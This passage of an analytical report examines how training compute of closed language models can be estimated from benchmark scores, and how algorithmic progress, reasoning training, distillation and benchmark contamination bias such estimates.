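Another approach is to estimate the least compute that could have produced the score, rather than the compute a typical model would need. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* provides a suitable curve, which estimates the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. At 10^24 FLOP, that score is 42% on GPQA, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5. DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 42% on GPQA Diamond, would be almost exactly on the curve, though the two GPQA results come from different tests.

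The researchers checked whether the boundary moves by dividing models released up to March 2025 into four periods. They fitted the boundary to one period and counted how many models from the next scored above it. On four of the six benchmarks (GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning), the share of models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The boundary kept rising on MATH Level 5 and rose less on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions.

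This test is less strict than it sounds. The error is 2 percentage points if 4% of models beat the boundary instead of 2%, but also if none do, so a boundary that was much too high would pass. Most of the periods were also only three months long. If progress is 6-fold a year and a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, scores at fixed compute would rise by only 2.3 points in three months, which is easy to miss.

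Better evidence of stability comes from about 2,400 further models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, that the researchers tested themselves. The old boundary still lay above the best scores on most tasks. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where the improvement came mostly from high-compute models.

The results look quite different when parameters are held constant instead of compute. Between the start and end of the data, the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5. Training on more tokens, and so with more compute, probably explains some of that gain. But the rise on MATH Level 5 is so large that an old curve for that benchmark is of little use for a new model.

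If q(C) is the boundary score at compute C and a closed model scores s, then the compute at which q(C) = s is a lower bound on the model's training compute. A model trained with less would have to score above the boundary for its compute, and only about 2% of models do.

On GPQA, a score of 42% gives a lower bound of about 10^24 FLOP on training compute. DeepSeek-V2 used about that much and Nemotron-4 340B used 18 times as much, so the bound holds for both. It doesn't indicate how far a model's compute exceeds it. A lower bound can help show that a model exceeds a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, but not that it falls below one.

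The bound is only valid under certain conditions:

- The boundary has to be up to date. If a new training method raises the best attainable score, an old boundary will be too low and the lower bound on compute too high. This is already a problem on MATH Level 5.
- The data have to include recipes as good as the closed developer's. The researchers acknowledge that the true boundary could be higher if a group of models missing from their data consistently does better. Their main data come from models that anyone can download, so the best closed developers could be such a group.
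- The closed model has to take the test under the same conditions as the others.
- The estimator has to allow for repeated tries. Someone who calculates bounds from six benchmarks and keeps the highest has up to a 12% chance of being wrong, instead of 2%. Choosing a model because its score is surprisingly high raises the chance too.

The 2% figure is the share of models at a given level of compute that beat the boundary, not the chance that a model with a given score used less compute than the bound. If small models vastly outnumber large ones, a fair share of high-scoring models could be unusually good small ones.

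### Epoch AI's filter

Epoch AI accounts for algorithmic progress by restricting which models it calibrates on instead of adding a time term. It fits a curve to the Llama 3 family alone and keeps only models that score at least as high as that curve for their compute. It reasoned that the closed models it wanted to estimate, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were probably more efficient than Llama 3. Including older, less efficient models in the calibration would have made the compute estimates too high.

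The GPQA Diamond results roughly illustrate the filter's effect. A line through Llama 3.1 405B's score, rising 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, predicts about 48% at GPT-4's compute and 47% at Nemotron-4 340B's. GPT-4 scored 33% and Nemotron 42%, so the filter would drop both. It would keep DeepSeek-V2, which scored 42% against a predicted 32%. The remaining models have higher scores for their compute, which raises the fitted curve and lowers the compute estimates for closed models.

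The filter removes the worst mismatches, but the remaining models still aren't equally efficient. When Epoch AI hid DeepSeek-V2's compute and estimated it from the others, it got 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 4.6 times too high. The estimate from GPT-4 alone was off by a factor of 118. Comparing the two slightly overstates the filter's benefit, because the new estimate also draws on several models and benchmarks.

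Selecting models by their scores can cause errors in the other direction. A model can pass the filter because its developer was efficient, because it got a lucky score, or because its recorded compute is too low. Models with unlucky scores or overstated compute tend to drop out, so the errors no longer cancel and the curve ends up somewhat too high. If a closed model's developer is no more efficient than Meta, the filtered curve will tend to underestimate the model's compute.

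A bigger problem is that the standard of efficiency stays fixed while algorithms keep improving. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024. A closed model released two years later would look 36 times too large if progress was 6-fold a year, and 400 times too large if it was 20-fold. Using a more recent standard would reduce the error. With 6-fold progress, calibrating on models that are on average six months older than the closed model would cause an error of only about 2.4-fold. But this requires enough recent models with known compute, and there may be very few at the top of the range.

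Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute from its benchmark scores because Google had released it later than the other models Epoch had estimated this way, and algorithmic progress would probably have made the estimate too high. Epoch still listed the model as likely to be above 10^25 FLOP, with the confidence label "Speculative", because it performed at least as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Google had the computing resources for training on that scale.

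Comparing Gemini 2.0 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro has the same weakness as a numerical estimate, since a newer model can match an older one with less compute. Epoch AI estimated Gemini 1.5 Pro's training compute at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If Gemini 2.0 Pro had only matched its scores, a 1.6-fold gain in efficiency would have been enough to bring the newer model's compute down to the 10^25 threshold. If efficiency improves 6-fold a year, that gain takes about three months. The case for placing Gemini 2.0 Pro above the threshold therefore rests mostly on Google's resources and on how far the model's scores exceeded its predecessor's.

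## Post-training, reasoning and distillation

A developer can raise a model's benchmark scores within months, with little additional pretraining, by improving its post-training, training it to reason at length before answering, or training it on the outputs of a stronger model. A correction for release date can miss these gains because it assumes that models improve gradually as better methods spread.

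### Two versions of one model

In Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond, the February 2024 version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45% and the September 2024 version scored 58%. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 13-point rise implies that the September version used 12 times as much compute. With Llama 3.1 405B as the reference point, the estimates are 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for the February version and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the September version.

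Google has not disclosed what changed, but it is very unlikely to have done twelve times as much pretraining. Epoch AI puts Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and twelve times that is 1.9 × 10^26, which only Grok-3 exceeds in Epoch's mid-2025 list. Better post-training is a more plausible explanation, perhaps with some extra pretraining. Chance may also have played a part. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 4 points, and a difference 4 points smaller or larger would give a factor of 6 or 25 instead of 12.

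Other models changed less between versions.

| Model | Earlier score | Later score | Implied rise in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% (May 2024) | 49% (August 2024) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% (June 2024) | 58% (October 2024) | 1.5× |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41% (May 2024) | 49% (September 2024) | 4.6× |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% (February 2024) | 58% (September 2024) | 12× |

Epoch AI records 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP for both Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released three months apart. The later model scored 7 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 17 points higher on MATH Level 5. From these scores, one would estimate that it used 3.8 and 10 times as much compute, respectively. Meta may have changed the pretraining data too, so post-training may not explain the whole gain. Further tuning doesn't always raise scores. Hermes 2 Theta, Nous Research's tuned version of Llama 3 70B, scored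 37%, compared with 38% for Meta's version.

Testing several versions of a closed model is therefore worthwhile, because if they share the same pretraining, any difference between their compute estimates is almost entirely error.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers often express the benefit of a technique as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score by the same amount. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation in four steps:

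1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute and given the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to score p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

C′ is the score-equivalent compute of the enhanced model, so someone who ignored the enhancement would overestimate its training compute by exactly this gain.

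Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running experiments, and many of their figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The table gives some of their other results.

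| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to think step by step | more than 9 on many benchmarks | none |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and mathematics text | about 5 in science and engineering, more than 67 in mathematics | about 10% |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% |
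| InstructGPT (fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences) | more than 3,900 for following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | about 0.3% |

Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training compute.

Testers control the prompt and the tools, so those effects largely cancel out if every model gets the same ones. Fine-tuning is part of the model itself, and a tester can't remove it. Suppose the closed model's post-training has a gain of G and the typical gain in the calibration set is G₀. Then:

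log10 C(actual) = log10 C(score-equivalent) − log10(G / G₀)

With G = 10 and G₀ = 4, the estimate is 2.5 times too high. The formula is hard to apply because outsiders don't know G for a closed model, and the InstructGPT figures suggest that G can vary greatly between benchmarks.

### Reasoning models

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the same measure to a newer technique, training models to write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, is generally considered the first such reasoning model. Reasoning models learn to write these steps largely through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions or programming tasks, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

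This takes extra compute during training, to generate the attempts and update the model's parameters, and during use, because the model writes far more tokens per answer. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* separates the two because extra compute during use could undermine rules based on training compute, whereas the effects of generating more text during training are harder to predict.

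A small amount of reinforcement learning can raise scores a lot. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from about 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Those steps took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. At the usual slope, a fifth more pretraining compute would add only about one point on GPQA Diamond.

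OpenAI's o1 probably began as GPT-4o, although OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77% at its highest effort setting. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 12 points, the 29-point difference implies that o1 used 260 times as much as GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks the actual increase in compute was most likely under 20%.

Epoch AI's estimate of the compute-equivalent gain for this pair is only about 9, because it used a curve fitted to OpenAI's GPT models. A gain of 9 for 29 points implies a slope of about 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, two and a half times the usual slope. That curve is probably too steep, since later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that leaving out other algorithmic improvements could lead it to underestimate the gain from reasoning. The estimate may also be partly circular,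 because Epoch AI's published compute figure for GPT-4o came from benchmark scores.

For Claude, Epoch AI compared 3.5 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that 3.7 is 3.5 with reasoning training added. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. With the largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as high on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, and barely any on GeoBench, which involves locating photographs.

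### Why one score can't separate two kinds of compute

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the gains from reasoning training and longer thinking, which were roughly equal. Because the gains multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about 3 from each.

Turning off extended thinking therefore removes only part of the problem. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still benefits from reasoning training and still uses extra compute at inference, because it writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplies its output by another 10 to 20.

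A simple model of the score has to include both kinds of compute:

score = a + k × log10 C + h × log10 T

C is training compute, T is the number of tokens the model writes per answer, and k and h are the points gained from a tenfold increase in each. Solving for training compute gives:

log10 C = (score − a − h × log10 T) / k

A large model that reasons briefly can get the same score as a smaller one that reasons for longer. In the Claude figures, writing 10 to 20 times as many tokens raised scores about as much as tripling training compute. If that relationship held generally, ignoring a tenfold difference in tokens would change the compute estimate by a factor of about 2.4 to 3.2. Testers can count the tokens a closed model writes, but they can't see how much reinforcement learning it has had.

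For this reason, Epoch AI did not impute the training compute of o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It still lists all three as likely above 10^25 FLOP, because OpenAI and Google had enough compute and probably started from models at least as capable as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It considers the smaller o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini likely below that.

Training compute imputed from benchmark scores would be misleading for the small models. Epoch AI gives o4-mini 144.9 points and GPT-4.5 137.2 in an edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index with models up to December 2025. Between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, the index rises about 7 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, o4-mini would seem to have taken about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4.5. But if o4-mini took less than 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-4.5 took the 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates, o4-mini took less than one sixth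 as much.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The same reversal can happen between a company's flagship models. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the index, 12.8 points more than GPT-4.5. At the Llama rate, that gap would imply more than 60 times as much training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less, though this is an outside judgement because OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model.

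Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI putting its effort into post-training a smaller model. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning techniques then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The saving depends on the benchmark, and Epoch AI based its estimate on limited data.

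OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training. But post-training a larger model takes more time and more experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something soon. The comparison covers only each model's final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

The share of compute that goes to post-training has changed over time. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, too fast to continue for much more than a year. Two models with the same total training compute could therefore score very differently depending on how their developers divided it, and a curve fitted to total compute would not account for the difference.

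### Calibrating on open reasoning models

Comparing closed reasoning models with open ones should remove much of the error. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, 5.5 points below o1. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, starting from R1 puts o1 at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas starting from GPT-4o puts it at an implausible 10^28. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10^25, within a factor of 4 of the estimate from R1. This is only a rough check, because that figure assumes o1 was built on GPT-4o, whose compute was itself estimated from benchmark scores.

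Fitting a proper curve requires more models. Epoch AI had too few data points for a good fit when it tried to measure reasoning gains for Qwen and DeepSeek. Many more open reasoning models have appeared since, but some add little information about the slope. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released eight months after R1, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as R1. It scored 5.3 points higher on the index, which would imply 5.6 times as much compute at the Llama rate. So even reasoning models from one developer can differ a lot in how efficiently they use training compute.

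A calibration set of reasoning models would need to hold several things constant, or at least measure them:

- **The post-training recipe.** *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested small models on puzzles, using ten model sizes and eleven pretraining budgets from 6.5 × 10^16 to 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining still scored higher after the same fine-tuning. This is encouraging, though the budgets were at least five orders of magnitude below those of leading models.
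- **The amount and type of reinforcement learning.** A single total isn't enough. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that the compute can go into more attempts, longer attempts, more updates or more trainable parameters. Judging the attempts takes compute as well.
- **The number of tokens per answer.** Settings such as "high" can mean different things at different companies, so a common token limit or a correction for tokens written would be safer.
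- **Access to tools.** Epoch AI found that o3 does significantly better with tools than without them, although its training compute is the same.

The puzzle experiments also suggest that the recipe can change the slope as well as the level. Fine-tuning on answers alone raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt at every scale, but its benefit for the share solved at least once in 16 attempts shrank as models grew. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning did better on the 16-attempt measure, especially on harder puzzles.

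Some of the necessary data may already be available, since a copy of Epoch AI's database on DataHub, last updated in March 2026, has a separate field for post-training compute. With enough entries in that field, an estimator could fit separate terms for pretraining and post-training compute. A closed model's score alone could not determine both amounts, so the estimator would have to assume a ratio between them. A set of open reasoning models could make the method usable again, but with wider intervals than it had for 2024 models.

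### How a small model inherits a large one's ability

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model, which is usually larger. Suppose the next word in a training text is "cup", and the teacher gives "cup" a probability of 60% and "mug" 25%. In ordinary pretraining, only "cup" counts as correct. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities also gets the information that "mug" would have been reasonable. The loss for each token becomes:

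loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

The sum is over every possible next token a, where p(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(a) is the student's. The student can learn more from each token this way because the teacher has already learned many of the patterns in text.

Developers can also train the student on answers the teacher generates. This doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, so it works with a competitor's closed model. Strictly, distillation refers only to training on the teacher's probabilities, but people commonly use the word for both methods.

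The most thorough experiments on the first method are by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicted the student's loss to within about 1%. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A better teacher usually helped up to a point, then made the student worse. This effect, known as the capacity gap, occurred because the student could no longer imitate the teacher well.

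They also found that, with enough data or compute, ordinary training always did at least as well as distillation. The overestimate for a distilled model should therefore be largest when the model has had relatively little training for its size.

Training on generated text can take very little compute. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and Epoch AI notes that around 4 billion tokens can be enough to distill R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, a tiny fraction of its pretraining compute.

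The table below estimates compute from GPQA Diamond scores, starting from Llama 3.1 405B and assuming that each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points. The approximate compute for the student models assumes that they were pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens, the number implied by the recorded compute for Qwen2.5-72B.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Estimate from score (FLOP) | Approximate compute (FLOP) | Overestimate |
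|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 71.5% | 1.9 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^24 | 490× |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.1% | 3.2 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 90× |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1% | 1.8 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 120× |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.1% | 2.6 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^23 | 35× |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.8% | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 9× |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored almost as high as Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 50 times as much compute to train. The students also learned to write long chains of thought, so distillation explains only part of these errors. Epoch AI estimates the saving in pretraining compute as several-fold on GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude on MATH. The GPQA figure is much lower than the overestimates in the table, partly because the saving depends on which models the students are compared with.

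Across a broad range of tasks, the savings are probably smaller. Epoch AI's best guess is that they are several-fold, based on evidence it calls weak. For example, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's mini models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled versions of larger ones, often do worse on tests of factual recall. Including such a test could help reveal a distilled model, which would score low on it relative to its reasoning scores.

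### Which compute to count

The training compute of a distilled model can mean the student's own training or can include the teacher's. Busbridge and colleagues divide the total into three parts. With the usual approximation of two operations per parameter for each token, their formula becomes:

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

As before, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. S and T stand for student and teacher. The first term is the compute used to train the student, the second is the compute used to run the teacher on the student's training text, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher.

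Suppose a student model with 20 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens using the outputs of a teacher model with 200 billion parameters, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, running the teacher takes 4 × 10^24, and training the teacher takes 1.8 × 10^25.

| What the total includes | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Student's training only | 1.2 × 10^24 |
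| Student's training and running the teacher | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| Student's and teacher's training | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| All three | 2.3 × 10^25 |

The largest total is 19 times the smallest, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP falls between them. None of the totals is wrong. Leaving out the teacher's training makes sense if the teacher already exists or serves customers itself, but it omits most of the compute if the developer built the teacher only to train this student.

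Organisations differ on what to include in a model's training compute. Epoch AI adds up the model's own pretraining and post-training and leaves out related work such as generating synthetic data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) reports that draft guidelines from the European Commission count teacher models used for distillation, and it supports doing so. Like the Frontier Model Forum, it also recommends that developers exclude openly available resources. A freely downloadable teacher might therefore be excluded even though a closed one would count.

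Synthetic data raises the same question. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write training text for Phi-4, and Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about 25% as much compute as pretraining Phi-4. That share is unusually high, but it excludes the compute used to train GPT-4o.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is a good example of the ambiguity. Google describes it as distilled from Gemini 1.5 Pro, and according to a note in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond table, Flash "implicitly includes" the larger model's training compute. The September 2024 version of Flash scored 49%, 4 points more than the February version of Pro. At the usual slope, that gap would suggest that Flash took about twice as much training compute as Pro. That could be roughly true if Flash's total includes Pro's training, but it is very unlikely for Flash alone.

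A benchmark score doesn't determine whether a distilled model's training compute should include the teacher's, so the estimator has to specify this before calling an estimate too high or too low. Busbridge and colleagues found that, when they counted the teacher's training, distillation always gave a worse result than ordinary training with the same total compute. If this result from small models carries over to larger ones, a figure imputed from the score should be too high for the student alone and too low for the student and teacher together.

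### Errors at both ends

In the rest of this section, a distilled model's training compute includes only the compute used to train the student, which is how most databases record it. Under this definition, distilled models can bias the estimates in either direction.

Suppose distillation raises a model's score by 8 points, and a tenfold increase in compute raises it by 12. If no model in the calibration set is distilled, the compute estimate for a distilled closed model will be too high by a factor of 4.6. If half the calibration models at every level of compute are distilled, the fitted line rises by 4 points. The estimate will then be too low by a factor of 2.2 for a closed model that isn't distilled, and too high by the same factor for one that is. The errors cancel on average if the whole calibration set is distilled to the same degree as the closed model.

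Students are usually smaller than other models, so they raise the lower end of the line more than the upper end. For example, if a line runs from 32% at 10^24 FLOP to 51% at 3.8 × 10^25, and distillation raises only the lower end, to 38%, the slope falls from 12 to about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. The compute estimate will then be about 1.7 times too low for a closed model that scores 45%, and about 1.7 times too high for one that scores 57%. Distilled students can therefore cause overestimates for closed models beyond the top of the calibration set.

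Epoch AI keeps only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, which could make this problem worse. Distilled models score highly for their recorded compute, so they are more likely to pass this filter. For example, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick would probably pass, but Meta trained them partly by distillation from the much larger Llama 4 Behemoth.

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they estimated algorithmic progress, but they acknowledge that public information often isn't enough to identify them, because developers often don't disclose how they trained a model. They suggest that even o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Including the distilled models lowered their estimate of annual progress only from about 6-fold to 5-fold. This suggests that distillation has little effect on the overall trend, though it could still cause large errors for individual models.

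*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the source of the 16- to 60-fold catch-up rates, argues against leaving them out because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones, so the compute this saves is a real part of progress. That is a good reason to include them when measuring how little compute developers need to match an earlier model. For estimating a particular closed model's compute, it is more important that the calibration models had about as much help from teachers as the closed model did.

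Even the developer of an open model may not know how much the model gained from other models' outputs. In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that once one Chinese developer has trained on an American model's outputs, others can train on that developer's model. Part of the final model's benchmark score would then come from a closed model that the final developer never used directly.

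Developers sometimes rule out help from a larger model. According to Epoch AI, Dario Amodei has said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore be read as the model's own training compute, although it could still be wrong if some of the calibration models were distilled. For a closed model with no such statement, an analyst can fit the curve with and without the models known or suspected to be distilled and report both results.

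## Contaminated benchmarks and training aimed at the test

A benchmark score can also mislead because the developer, deliberately or not, prepared the model for that particular test. This can happen in three ways:

- Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in the training data.
- Training on the test task means training on material that resembles the benchmark but doesn't include its questions, such as thousands of other multiple-choice questions.
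- Selective reporting means testing several versions of a model, or running many benchmarks, and publishing only the best results.

Contamination is often accidental. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes. Web scraping picks up copies of the benchmark files, as well as blog posts and teaching materials that repeat the problems, and instruction-tuning data contain similar questions. Some developers also add benchmark questions on purpose. Paraphrased and translated questions also count as contamination, so a search for exact matches won't find every leak.

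Training on the test task may leave no benchmark examples in the training data for a contamination check to find. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that picks pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Even the top-ranked documents were only moderately similar to any example.

### From extra points to a compute error

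If preparation for the test adds Δ points to a closed model's score, and scores rise k points per tenfold increase in compute, the compute estimate is too high by:

error factor = 10^(Δ / k)

At the usual slopes, five extra points make the compute estimate 2.6 times too high on GPQA Diamond and 2.0 times too high on MATH Level 5.

The error is larger where the curve is flat. The table shows what five extra points do on the illustrative S-curve for GPQA Diamond.

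| Score without inflation | Inflated score | Overestimate of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 12× |
| 51% | 56% | 2.5× |
| 60% | 65% | 2.4× |
| 80% | 85% | 3.4× |
| 90% | 95% | 12× |

Old benchmarks are therefore doubly risky. Their questions have been public for longest, and the best models score near the ceiling.

### Why the error can go either way

As with distillation, inflated scores in the calibration set have the opposite effect and make a closed model with an honest score look too small. With both kinds of inflation, the formula becomes:

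error factor = 10^((Δ_closed − Δ_set) / k)

When scores rise 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute (k = 12), the estimate for the closed model will be 2.6 times too low if contamination or training aimed at the test adds five points to every calibration model's score but none to the closed model's. If the closed model's score also gains five points, the errors cancel.

Inflated scores can also change the slope of the fitted line. Suppose uncontaminated scores run from 32% at 10^24 FLOP to 51% at 3.8 × 10^25, and leaks raise only the top score, to 55%. The slope increases from 12 to about 15 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. The estimate for a closed model with an uncontaminated score of 57% then falls from 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^25.

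### How many points a leak adds

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) measured the effect of contamination by mixing benchmark questions into pretraining text and comparing accuracy on them with accuracy on questions held back. For a model with 350 million parameters and 7 billion training tokens, accuracy on the leaked questions was 11 points higher when each appeared 4 times, 25 points higher at 12 times and 51 points higher at 144 times. Larger models gained more from the same leak, but when the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, the gain followed no clear pattern, and a single appearance of each question added at most about 3 points.

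If a benchmark score rises 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, an 11-point gain from contamination would make the compute estimate about 8 times too high. Such gains may not carry over to leading models, because a few copies of a question are a far smaller share of 15 trillion training tokens than of 7 billion.

Leaks in post-training data can also inflate compute estimates. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 14,000 examples, including three copies of six whole benchmarks. The resulting model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. At the usual slope, that 10.8-point gain would make the training compute look eight times as large. The gain was 18 points on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, but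 zero on another, AMC 2023.

### How much leakage released models show

The most direct check on a released model is to give it new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

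The new problems were written to match the difficulty of the old ones. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

The models with the largest drops scored 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, which points to partial memorisation.

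This contamination leads to underestimates of closed models' training compute, because it mostly affects models that anyone can download, which are likely to be in a calibration set. If leaks raised the calibration scores by an average of 3 points on a benchmark where scores rise 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute, estimates for unaffected closed models would be too low by a factor of 1.8.

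A small drop doesn't prove that a model never saw the questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. If so, the leak adds few points and has little effect on a compute estimate.

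Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrase. Because paraphrasing can make a question harder for every model, they subtracted a clean Llama 2 model's drop in accuracy from each model's drop. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases.

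They first tried the measure on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. It showed an average inflation of 18.7 points for models fine-tuned on the test questions and −1.2 points for models fine-tuned only on the legitimate training questions. They then applied it to 47 downloadable models on four benchmarks and found a median inflation of zero and a 95th percentile of 3.5 points. The largest was 16.4 points, for Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. Ranking the models by their scores on paraphrases gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

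Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination is largely uniform across these models. A median of zero would also be consistent with very little contamination. Either way, most of the error would cancel if closed models were similar, but the sample doesn't include any. Stable rankings are also less reassuring for compute estimates than for leaderboards. At a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, an inflation of 3.5 points doubles the estimate even if the model's rank stays the same, and 16.4 points would multiply it by 23.

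Other evidence suggests that the problem affects models less evenly. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) deleted, rewrote and added noise to parts of benchmark problems, then looked for models that did suspiciously well. Such results were widespread but varied between models, so similar scores from two models may not be equally reliable.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* includes a test based on score-compute curves. If scores on two benchmarks are both S-curves in compute, the log-odds of a right answer on one should be roughly a straight-line function of the log-odds on the other. The researchers fitted:

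logit(AIME 2025) = α + β × logit(MATH-500) + γ × N

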